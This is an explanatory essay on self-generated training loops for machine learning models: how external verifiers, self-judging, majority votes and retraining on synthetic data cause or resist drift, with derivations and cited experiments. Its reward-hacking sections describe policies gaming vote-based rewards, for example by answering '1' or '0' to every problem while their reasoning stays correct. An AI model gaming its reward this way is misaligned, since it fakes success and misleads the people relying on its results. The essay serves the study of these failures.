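# Why training loops with an external check resist drift, and where they still fail

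## What a self-generated training loop is and what drift means

In a self-generated training loop, a machine learning system produces the data it trains on. In each round, the system makes a batch of attempts at a task, some kind of judge rates them, and training adjusts the system according to the ratings. The adjusted system then makes the next batch. Developers use this method for game-playing programs and language models, partly because it can continue after human-made examples run out. The risk is that the system also trains on its own mistakes.

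A program can learn a board game by playing against itself. At first its moves are random. It plays both sides of a game to the end, the rules determine who won, and training adjusts its play based on the result. The updated program then plays the next games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a program called AlphaZero this way on chess, shogi and Go.

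A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by giving a probability to each possible next token. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had such a model grade its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. After that, the model produced its own training data. It wrote four answers to each new request and graded each one out of five. The researchers paired the best-graded answer with the worst-graded one and trained the model to prefer the better one. The resulting model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

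Both systems make their own training data, but only the language model also grades its own attempts. The rules of the game determine whether a position is checkmate, whichever program is playing. In the language-model loop, the model that wrote an answer also scores it out of five, so the score depends on the model's current state.

### The four parts of a loop

Any such loop has four parts, each of which can change during training or stay put.

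The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible move or answer. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as a game, answer or proof.

The *source of tasks or opponents* determines what the policy can attempt. It may be a fixed list of exam questions or the policy itself. In *self-play*, a policy trains against current or past copies of itself, or on problems it generates.

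The *judge* is the rule, program, person or model that decides how good a rollout is. A *verifier* is a judge that consists of a fixed program or rule and whose verdict does not depend on the model in training. Examples are the rules of chess and a script that compares a number with an answer key. Researchers often use the word more loosely. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for language models that grade answers.

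The last part is the *update*, the procedure that turns verdicts into changes in the policy.

Which of these parts depend on the policy varies from loop to loop, and a method's name can mislead. In the board-game loop, the opponent gets stronger whenever the policy does, while the judge never changes. In the main experiments of Yuan and colleagues, a separate model with fixed weights wrote the new requests, while the judge changed every round because it was the policy itself. Both loops train on their own output, but they differ in where their verdicts come from, which matters most here. An *externally checked loop* takes its verdicts from a verifier, and a *self-judged loop* takes them from the model itself.

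Whether a training loop is self-generated or externally checked depends on the evidence used to grade the output, not on whether the agent contacts the outside world during a rollout. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can search the web at length and still have a language model grade its final answer.

### Two ways to update a policy

The simpler update, *filter-and-retrain*, uses accepted rollouts as training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed this for language models that reason in writing. They start with a large set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for each question. A filter keeps only the rollouts whose answer matches the known one, the researchers fine-tune the model on those, and the improved model tries the questions again.

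The filter checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume reasoning that reaches a right answer is generally better than reasoning that reaches a wrong one, but a lucky guess preceded by nonsensical reasoning also passes. A question the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so they show the model the right answer as a hint, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and store the result as though there had been no hint.

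The other common update, *policy gradient*, also uses the failures. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system on rewards. Write $x$ for a task, $y$ for a rollout, $r(y)$ for its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$. The goal of training is a high average reward $J(\theta)$. In the form that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the direction of change that raises $J$ fastest is

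$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(y)-\bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on task $x$. In words: sample a task, sample a rollout, and work out which change in the parameters would make that rollout more likely. Then push in that direction by an amount equal to the rollout's reward minus the average reward. A rollout that beats the average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

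Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and the judge accepts two, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward of 0.25, so accepted attempts get +0.75, rejected ones get −0.25, and the weights sum to zero. If the judge had accepted all eight or none, every weight would be zero and the problem would not change the policy.

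Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1, so any parameter change that makes some rollouts more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own rollouts is therefore exactly zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant such as $\bar r(x)$. The subtraction makes estimates from a few samples vary less. Practical algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average and how far they let the policy move in one step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the average, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) computes it from a group of rollouts on the same task, much as in the example.

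Filtering and the policy-gradient update are closely related. Zelikman and colleagues show that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no average subtracted, the policy-gradient formula discards every wrong rollout and raises the probability of the right ones. Their filtering method does the same, apart from some shortcuts in how it samples and how many steps it takes on one batch.

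Neither update includes a term for correctness. The reward $r(y)$ is the number the judge assigns, so both updates reinforce a wrong rollout that receives a 1 just as they would a correct one.

### Error, noise and drift

A single wrong output is an ordinary error, and a training loop can survive many of them. Their effect depends on how the next round handles them.

Some errors in the verdicts are *noise*, meaning that they average out. The model in the loop of Yuan and colleagues samples its grades just as it samples its answers, so the same answer may get a 3 on one occasion and a 4 on another. The researchers had it grade each answer three times and took the mean. To see what this can and cannot repair, write the $k$-th grade of an answer as $q+b+\varepsilon_k$. Here $q$ is the quality the answer really has, $b$ is a leaning that the grader shows every time, for instance towards long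 answers, and $\varepsilon_k$ is chance. The mean of $K$ grades is

$$q+b+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k .$$

With more grades the last term shrinks towards zero. The leaning $b$ stays exactly where it was, however many grades go into the mean.

Over many rounds the difference grows. If chance knocks the policy one step in a random direction each round, most of the steps cancel, and after $T$ rounds the policy is typically about $\sqrt{T}$ steps from where it began. If a leaning pushes it the same way each round, it is $T$ steps away. After a hundred rounds that is ten steps against a hundred. (Real steps are not all the same size, so this is only a picture of the tendency.)

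*Drift* is the cumulative movement of a model away from the intended goal as each round of training builds on the last. Unlike a single error, it has a direction and accumulates over rounds, and unlike noise, it doesn't go away with more samples. When the model grades its own outputs, the bias in the grades can also change between rounds. For example, if training on this round's grades makes the model favor long answers more, the same parameters will produce the next round's grades, which may then favor long answers more too.

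STaR fine-tunes the original pretrained model in every round, rather than the model from the previous round, so changes to the weights do not accumulate. But the newest model still generates the training data, so a mistake can pass from one round to the next through the data.

Drift is also hard to notice from inside the loop, because the reward that training maximises may rise the whole time. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers of highly autonomous loops to report curves for both the reward computed within the loop and performance on frozen outside tests not used in training. A lasting gap between the two curves is a warning, though they say it does not identify a single cause.

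### Three sources of verdicts

A model's output can be judged by an outside fact, such as whether a game ended in checkmate, a program passed its tests, or a final number matches the answer key. When a language model earns its reward from an automatic check that accepts or rejects its output in this way, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models. *Tulu 3* replaced the learned reward of earlier methods with a deterministic function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics, where a script compares the extracted answer with the key, and instructions with checkable constraints, where each type of constraint has its own checking program. For code, the check may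 be a suite of tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) notes.

RLVR usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. The penalty depends on how much the new policy's outputs differ from the reference model's, regardless of whether they are better or worse, so it can slow drift but can't direct training toward the goal.

A check is "outside" if the policy cannot alter it by changing its own judgments. People can still have written it, as they did the answer key, the tests and the rules of chess.

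A verdict can instead rest on the model's own judgment. The model may grade its own answers, as in the loop of Yuan and colleagues, or the training program may count the model's most frequent answer as correct, which is the majority vote that Shafayat and colleagues study. A *pseudo-label* is an answer that training treats as correct even though it came from a model and not from an outside source.

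The remaining source is the judgment of users, or of people hired to stand in for them. Asking a person about every rollout would be slow, so developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would rate higher. Like a verifier, the reward model in the standard set-up stays frozen while the policy trains, but it only estimates people's opinions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate reduces many varied preferences to one score, and that a confident tone or tidy formatting may be enough to raise it. A common variant replaces the annotators with another language model. The verdicts then reflect that model's blind spots, which may or may not be the same as the policy's.

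### Reward hacking

Each of these verdicts is only a proxy for the goal. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. The grading instructions that Yuan and colleagues gave their model could allow this. They award points for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, a clear and well-organised answer in the style of an AI assistant, and expert quality, but no criterion explicitly requires the answer to be true. A fluent, well-organised but false answer could earn most of the points unless the grader's own knowledge led it to give a lower score.

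Researchers define the term in slightly different ways. Under a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a measured reward is *hackable* with respect to the true reward if there are two policies such that the measured reward ranks one strictly higher than the other and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. A reward can therefore be hackable even if no training run ever reaches the bad policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests checking during training whether the measured score rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. According to the paper, this check misses exploits that are present from the start and exploits that raise the score without changing the quality of the work. The broad definition above covers those cases too.

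Reward hacking and drift overlap, but they are different. A model can exploit a flaw in its judge in the first round, before any drift has accumulated. A model that judges itself can drift through small shifts in what it rates highly, without any single identifiable trick. Even if the verifier never changes, a loop can drift when the model exploits it a little more each round.

That last case complicates the central design question for these loops, which is what must stay fixed for errors to be corrected and not compounded. The policy has to change in order to learn. The judge is the natural part to keep fixed, but a frozen judge keeps any bias it has throughout training, so what it favors matters too. It is less clear whether tasks and opponents should stay fixed. A fixed set of questions is easy to audit, but the policy eventually exhausts it. An opponent that improves along with the policy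 keeps supplying new problems, but only of the kinds that arise when the two interact.

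## Fixed targets and model-dependent targets

Whether a loop moves towards correct outputs depends on how often its judge passes them compared with wrong ones. For the filter-and-retrain update, a few lines of arithmetic show how. Take a single question, and let $p$ be the share of the policy's rollouts that are correct. The judge passes a share $a$ of the correct rollouts and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, and training uses only those that pass. If the retrained policy reproduces the mix it trained on, its share of correct rollouts is

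$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The share of wrong rollouts, $1-p'$, has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a correct rollout, so each round multiplies the odds by $a/b$.

Suppose 20% of rollouts are correct, so the odds of a correct one are 0.25. A fixed check that passes every correct rollout and 10% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by 10. After one round they are 2.5, or 71% correct, and after two rounds they are 25, or 96% correct. Now suppose a judge replaces the fixed check, all the wrong rollouts give the same answer, and the judge passes 60% of correct rollouts but 80% of wrong ones. Out of 100 rollouts, 12 correct and 64 wrong ones pass, so only 16% of the training data is correct. After the next round, that falls to 12%.

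The direction depends only on the ratio of the pass rates for correct and wrong rollouts. A strict check that passes 10% of correct rollouts and 1% of wrong ones also multiplies the odds of a correct rollout by 10, though it needs ten times as many rollouts to collect the same amount of data.

A verifier gives the same verdict on a given output in every round, but when the policy is the judge, training changes the pass rates too. For example, suppose the judge accepts an answer if a second sample from the same policy agrees with it, and the question has one right and one wrong answer. The right answer passes with probability $p$ and the wrong one with probability $1-p$. The factor $a/b$ then equals the odds of a correct answer, so each round squares those odds. A policy that starts at 20% correct falls to 6% and then 0.4%, while one that starts at 60% rises to 69% and then 84%. Majority-vote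 training, which can end in collapse, depends on its starting point in much the same way.

A fixed judge does not guarantee progress. If a judge always passes 60% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones, the odds of a correct output fall by a quarter every round. Even a good check keeps multiplying those odds by 10 only if every wrong output has the same 10% chance of passing. If it always passes the same tenth of the wrong outputs, those are the only wrong outputs left after the first round, and the policy stays at the 71% correct it reached in that round.

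*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of the odds rule. In its model, an image generator produces $K$ images, a user picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. The chance of picking image $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is a fixed score for how much people like the image. As $K$ grows, the factor by which each round multiplies an image's probability approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average over the generator's output. For finite $K$, this factor is always below $K$, so choosing among four images raises an image's probability less than fourfold per round.

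### What the odds leave out

The formula assumes unlimited samples. If 1% of rollouts are correct and the policy makes 50 attempts, there is a 61% chance that none of them is correct. The training data then contains no correct rollouts, so the odds fall to zero and no later factor can raise them.

Even when nothing disappears entirely, small samples limit the result. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) study a loop that keeps each output with a probability equal to its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. If every round keeps the same number of outputs, $n_0$, then with probability at least 1/4 the policy stays at least $c/\sqrt{n_0}$ short of the best achievable reward ($c$ is a constant), however many rounds follow, because each round adds sampling noise of the same size. Increasing the number kept from round to round closes the gap. In a simple Gaussian case the best schedule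 grows exponentially, because later rounds shrink the errors of earlier ones, so errors matter most in the last rounds. Growing schedules also beat constant ones in their experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning.

The formula also treats each question separately. A neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on accepted answers to one question can improve or worsen its answers to others. Ferbach and colleagues avoid this problem in their basic result by assuming that the retrained model can match any distribution.

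Finally, the odds depend on how many rollouts are correct, not on how the correct ones differ. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a generator trained only on picked images converges to the highest-scoring part of its original output, while the probability of everything else goes to zero. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the loop loses variety as it improves. If every round also includes real data, the average score still ends up higher than it started, and the distance from the ideal distribution stays bounded.

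### Retraining with no judge

If a loop trains on all its outputs, $a$ and $b$ are equal and the odds don't change on average, but they do change in any particular run, and the changes accumulate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result *model collapse*, a degenerative process in which models trained on the output of earlier models drift away from the original data. Rare cases disappear first. Later the models converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and usually has much less variety.

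They trace collapse to three kinds of error: a finite sample misses things, a model may be unable to represent the data (as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps), and the training procedure may introduce a bias. Finite samples are enough to cause collapse on their own. Suppose each generation draws $M$ samples from the last and copies their frequencies exactly. An item with a probability below $1/M$ will appear less than once on average, and an item that fails to appear can never return. The process stops only when a single item remains, and the chance that a given item is the survivor equals its original probability. A policy that starts at 20% correct on a question would therefore have a 20% chance of ending up always right and an 80% chance of ending up always wrong.

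In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally show that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. When each generation fits a bell curve to $n$ samples from the previous generation's curve, the spread shrinks to zero after roughly $n$ rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Meta's language model OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this. Later generations did worse on the original test text. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Penalizing repeated phrases made performance worse. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers added a random 10%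 of the original data to each generation's training data.

The loop's own training signal may not show that the model is getting worse. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on each passage it had just written. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero while its loss on real text rose. In one run, it was producing only repetitive text after 133 updates. The collapse happened sooner with higher learning rates and larger models.

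The outcome also depends on what happens to the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data every round with adding each new batch to everything collected so far, including the original real data. They worked out the difference for linear regression with $d$ input variables, $N$ examples per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $k$ rounds the expected squared error is

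$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N-d-1}\times k \quad\text{(replacing)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2}\quad\text{(accumulating)}.$$

Round $i$ supplies a fraction $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times that error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 1.63 times the first model's with accumulation and 100 times with replacement.

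Their experiments mostly agree. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, and test loss rose when synthetic stories replaced the old data but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Replacing the data with ever larger, fully synthetic sets still made the models worse, but more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation does not come from volume alone. In an image generator for faces, though, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

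Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) identifies an extra error term in models that train on a mix of real and synthetic data, and finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that when data accumulate, the error stays bounded even as the real share falls towards zero. Much of the disagreement is over the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, so a bounded error 64% above the first model's doesn't count, though it is still worse. Keeping real data limits the damage but doesn't give the model a way to improve, because it adds no new verdicts about which outputs are good.

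### An outside judge with limited knowledge

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues add such verdicts to the same regression setting. They use "verifier" more broadly than we do here, to include a person or a stronger model, but their verifier stays fixed and is separate from the model in training.

In the one-dimensional version of their model, the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve from a few real measurements. Each round draws synthetic measurements around the current estimate, the verifier passes those that fall in a fixed interval, and the average of the passing ones becomes the new estimate. If the estimate is to the right of the interval's midpoint, the interval cuts off more samples on the right, and the average moves left. Ignoring sampling noise, at most 29% of the distance to the midpoint remains after each round when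 the interval extends one standard deviation either side of the midpoint, and at most 77% when it extends two. The estimate ends up at the midpoint whether or not the true mean is there.

In a variant where the interval has no lower end, the verifier rejects only values that are too high, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually falls below any bound. An external check on only one side of a problem can therefore allow drift on the other.

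In the full version the unknown is a list of regression coefficients $\theta^\star$. The verifier's acceptance rule is centred on its own version of them, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It passes a synthetic example $(x,y)$ if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

where $r$ sets how selective it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. The model never sees $\theta_c$, only which of its examples passed. The real data are used once, for the first estimate $\hat\theta^0$, and every later estimate comes from accepted synthetic examples alone.

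Filtering reduces variance by removing examples that a noisy first estimate produced by mistake, but a biased verifier shifts the estimate away from the true value. Even a single round of retraining helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the error from this bias. With an unbiased verifier, plenty of synthetic examples and the one-standard-deviation interval, one round cuts the squared error to roughly 8% of its former value.

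Over many rounds the bias decides the result. With $n_j$ accepted examples per direction in round $j$, Yi and colleagues prove that for a suitable retraining process there is a constant $\rho<1$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2+d\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}.$$

The first term is the starting distance from the verifier's center, which shrinks by a constant factor per round. The second is sampling noise, with older rounds counting for less. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, both terms vanish and the model converges to $\theta_c$. Stricter selection speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. If the verifier is unbiased, $\theta_c$ is the true value. If it is slightly biased, the model first improves as variance falls, then levels off or gets worse as it moves past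 the true value towards $\theta_c$. A strongly biased verifier makes the model worse than it was at the start. Without a verifier, the average update doesn't move the estimate, so accumulating data can only limit the error.

Yi and colleagues tested this in a simulation and on two generative models. In the simulation, 60 rounds with a biased verifier moved the estimate away from the true coefficients to the verifier's center. With an unbiased verifier, filtering consistently beat unfiltered retraining.

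Next they trained an image generator on only 500 images from MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 handwritten digits. The verifier was a separate network that scored how real an image looked. For each digit they kept the top 10% of the generator's images, retrained on those, and repeated this 40 times. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With a verifier trained on all 60,000 images, the best generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on the same 60,000. Most of the gain came early, and then quality leveled off. With weaker verifiers, quality leveled off sooner or declined, and without a verifier it degraded severely. The strong verifier had trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the loop had a lot of outside information to pass on. That verifier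 also rejected hard-to-draw variants more often, which reduced variety.

The third test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on unseen articles rose and then levelled off, while scores without the filter fluctuated around the starting level. The filter and the final test both measured word overlap, so the experiment confirms that the model moves towards what the verifier rewards but cannot show whether the summaries improved in other ways.

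The proofs cover linear regression, where a single true set of coefficients exists. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single "true model" to converge to. The practical lesson applies better to a narrow check, such as whether a final number is right, than to a general judgment of quality, where any real verifier has some bias.

### What a model can gain from its own scores

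Self-judged loops sometimes improve a model, which seems to conflict with a basic result of information theory that processing data cannot create information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains as *sharpening*. The model already contains the better answer but rarely produces it, and training on its own scores makes that answer more likely.

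One source of such hidden knowledge is that language models write one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, it splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.2. After B, there is only one continuation, so that answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, gives an answer that starts with A, although the most likely complete answer starts with B. Finding the most likely answer can be extremely hard, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore sample many answers, keep the one with the highest probability, and train on it.

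Huang and colleagues take the score from the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and keep it fixed. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from that model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

For $\beta=1$ this squares every probability and rescales, exactly as one round of the two-sample agreement judge does. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts all its weight on the original model's most probable answer. Sharpening therefore has a fixed end point, and if that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently.

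It also depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the original model gives to its best answer. If that probability is 1/100 on every question, a method that only samples and scores answers needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to its inverse, 100. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid this scaling, but only when the model family has extra structure they can exploit.

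In the experiments, correct answers tended to have higher probability than wrong ones for every combination of model and task. Training on the most probable of 50 answers raised the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% over its greedy answers on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. These are relative gains, measured at the best point in each training run, for combinations that had looked promising beforehand. Picking from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. A weak model's probabilities predicted correctness poorly, and for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

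At least one of the 50 answers was nearly always correct, partly by luck, since several tasks were multiple choice or true-or-false. Still, an answer key could often have picked out a correct answer when the model's own score did not.

### Value estimates as their own targets

The same problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. Many methods train a network to estimate the *value* of a situation, meaning the reward likely to follow from it. They train the estimate towards the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next situation, without waiting for the final outcome. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it makes the target change whenever the network changes.

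A standard example has two situations, A and then B, and a network with one parameter $w$ that gives A the value $w$ and B the value $2w$. No reward ever arrives, so both true values are zero. If the method discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9, the target for A is $0.9\times 2w=1.8w$. Moving a tenth of the way there gives

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+0.1\,(1.8w-w)=1.08\,w.$$

If $w$ starts at 1, a hundred updates at A raise it to about 2,200. Because A and B share a parameter, raising the estimate for A also raises A's target. If training also visited B, where the episode ends with no reward, the updates there would pull $w$ back down.

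A common remedy is a *target network*, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and stays frozen between refreshes. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, used one. In the two-situation example, refreshing the copy every ten updates brings $w$ to about 66 after a hundred updates. The growth is much slower but still in the wrong direction, because each new copy carries over the error. Training A on the total reward that follows, which is zero, shrinks $w$ by a tenth at every update. This target contains no estimate, so the network's mistakes cannot feed back into it.

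## Loops judged only by the model or its users

When a problem has no answer key, the training program can sample several attempts from the policy, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every attempt that gave it. This method is called *majority-vote reward*, and the most common answer is called a pseudo-label.

Suppose a policy answers a problem ten times. Four attempts give 12, three give the correct answer, 15, and the rest each give a different answer. Since 12 wins the vote, the four attempts that gave it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With the average reward of 0.4 as the baseline, the policy-gradient update gives each 12 a weight of +0.6 and every other attempt −0.4, including the three correct ones. With an answer key, each 15 would have had a weight of +0.7 and each 12 a weight of −0.3. Training on the vote makes the wrong answer more likely, so it becomes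 more likely to win the next vote.

Voting can still help, because wrong answers often differ from one another. If the policy is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a vote among 32 attempts almost always picks the right answer. Researchers call the vote's higher accuracy over a single attempt a *generation-verification gap*. As long as the gap exists, the policy can learn from the vote.

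### Training on votes and on true labels

Shafayat and colleagues tested this signal by comparing training on votes with the same training on an answer key. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics, with 16 problems per training step and 32 rollouts per problem. They trained separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; 919 from past papers of the AIME, an American invitational competition; and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set drawn mostly from a competition-training website. They measured progress on other competition papers not used in training.

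On MATH and AIME, the voted runs did as well as the labeled ones within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, the two runs improved at the same rate at first. The voted run then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that the labeled run eventually reached, and got worse, while the labeled run kept improving slowly. At the voted policy's peak, training on votes had about doubled the original model's accuracy on all three collections.

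When accuracy on DAPO fell, the training reward and the measured distance between the policy and the original model both jumped. The policy had found an easier way to earn reward from the vote. By step 1,200 it was answering every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8), it wrote the word "espionage" followed by 1.

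A policy that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward whether or not it is ever right. When all 32 rollouts agree, every weight in the update is zero, so only a weak penalty for moving away from the original model pushes the policy back toward that model.

The collapse did not require repeated exposure to the same problems. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, and the decline began around the middle of the first pass. On the easier MATH problems, collapse appeared only after more than two passes. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on hard problems, agreeing with itself is easier for the policy than learning the mathematics. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, showed a similar pattern, in that it was stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

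The result was different when they trained directly on the 30 unlabeled problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the policy settled on a single answer, but its accuracy stayed high. Their explanation is that with so few problems, the policy can settle on a separate answer for each, after which the votes give no further signal. With a long stream of new problems, the votes keep rewarding whatever makes answers agree in general, and answering "1" to everything does that best.

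Training on votes can be stable and still give worse results than training on true labels, even on a small set. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the AIME 2024 problems. The share of rollouts that gave the most common answer climbed much faster with votes than with true labels. The voted policy's accuracy stopped improving around step 125, soon after that share reached its ceiling. It ended at 22% on those problems, while the policy trained on true labels ended at 63%. The comparison is lopsided because the second policy trained on the answers to its own test, but it shows how much the voted policy could still have improved. The paper proposes giving less weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts already agree, and using the model's confidence to improve the vote. Together these changes raised accuracy to between 22%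 and 24%.

### The same collapse on science questions

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same failure outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 physics, chemistry and biology questions, using the most common of 16 answers as the label. The policy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question.

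The policy could still reason correctly. Asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. The vote compares only final answers, so the policy could earn full reward by making them all the same without changing its reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had predicted this exploit a year earlier, using mathematics problems as an example.

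The starting model also matters. Among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics improved with voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Its responses were varied, but its reasoning often did not support its answers, even when the answers were right. The researchers then trained the base version of this model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 examples of worked reasoning. After that, training on majority votes did improve it. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not help in this setting.

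### Why wrong votes often cancel

The votes are often wrong long before these collapses, yet the voted runs do not immediately fall behind the labeled ones, as they would if every wrong vote pushed the policy towards a wrong answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why.

A training step adds up the parameter changes from every problem in the batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. At the batch sizes used in practice, less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on a problem comes from that problem's own contribution, and the rest comes from the other problems. In the first batch of one run, 76 of the problems that could be compared had a wrong majority answer. The batch update, computed from votes, still increased the expected true reward on 82% of those 76.

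So the question is whether the errors add up across the batch. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true labels would give and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from votes on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp .$$

The *shrinkage*, $\beta$, is the fraction of the correct update that is missing from the update the votes produce. It acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The remainder, $E_\perp$, is at right angles to the correct update. Its length relative to the correct update is the *misdirection*, $R_\perp$, and only this part of the error changes where the policy goes.

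Errors add up across a batch much as noise and leanings do over many rounds: those that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel, and those that share a direction don't. For a batch of $B$ problems, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have a wrong vote, the misdirection is

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

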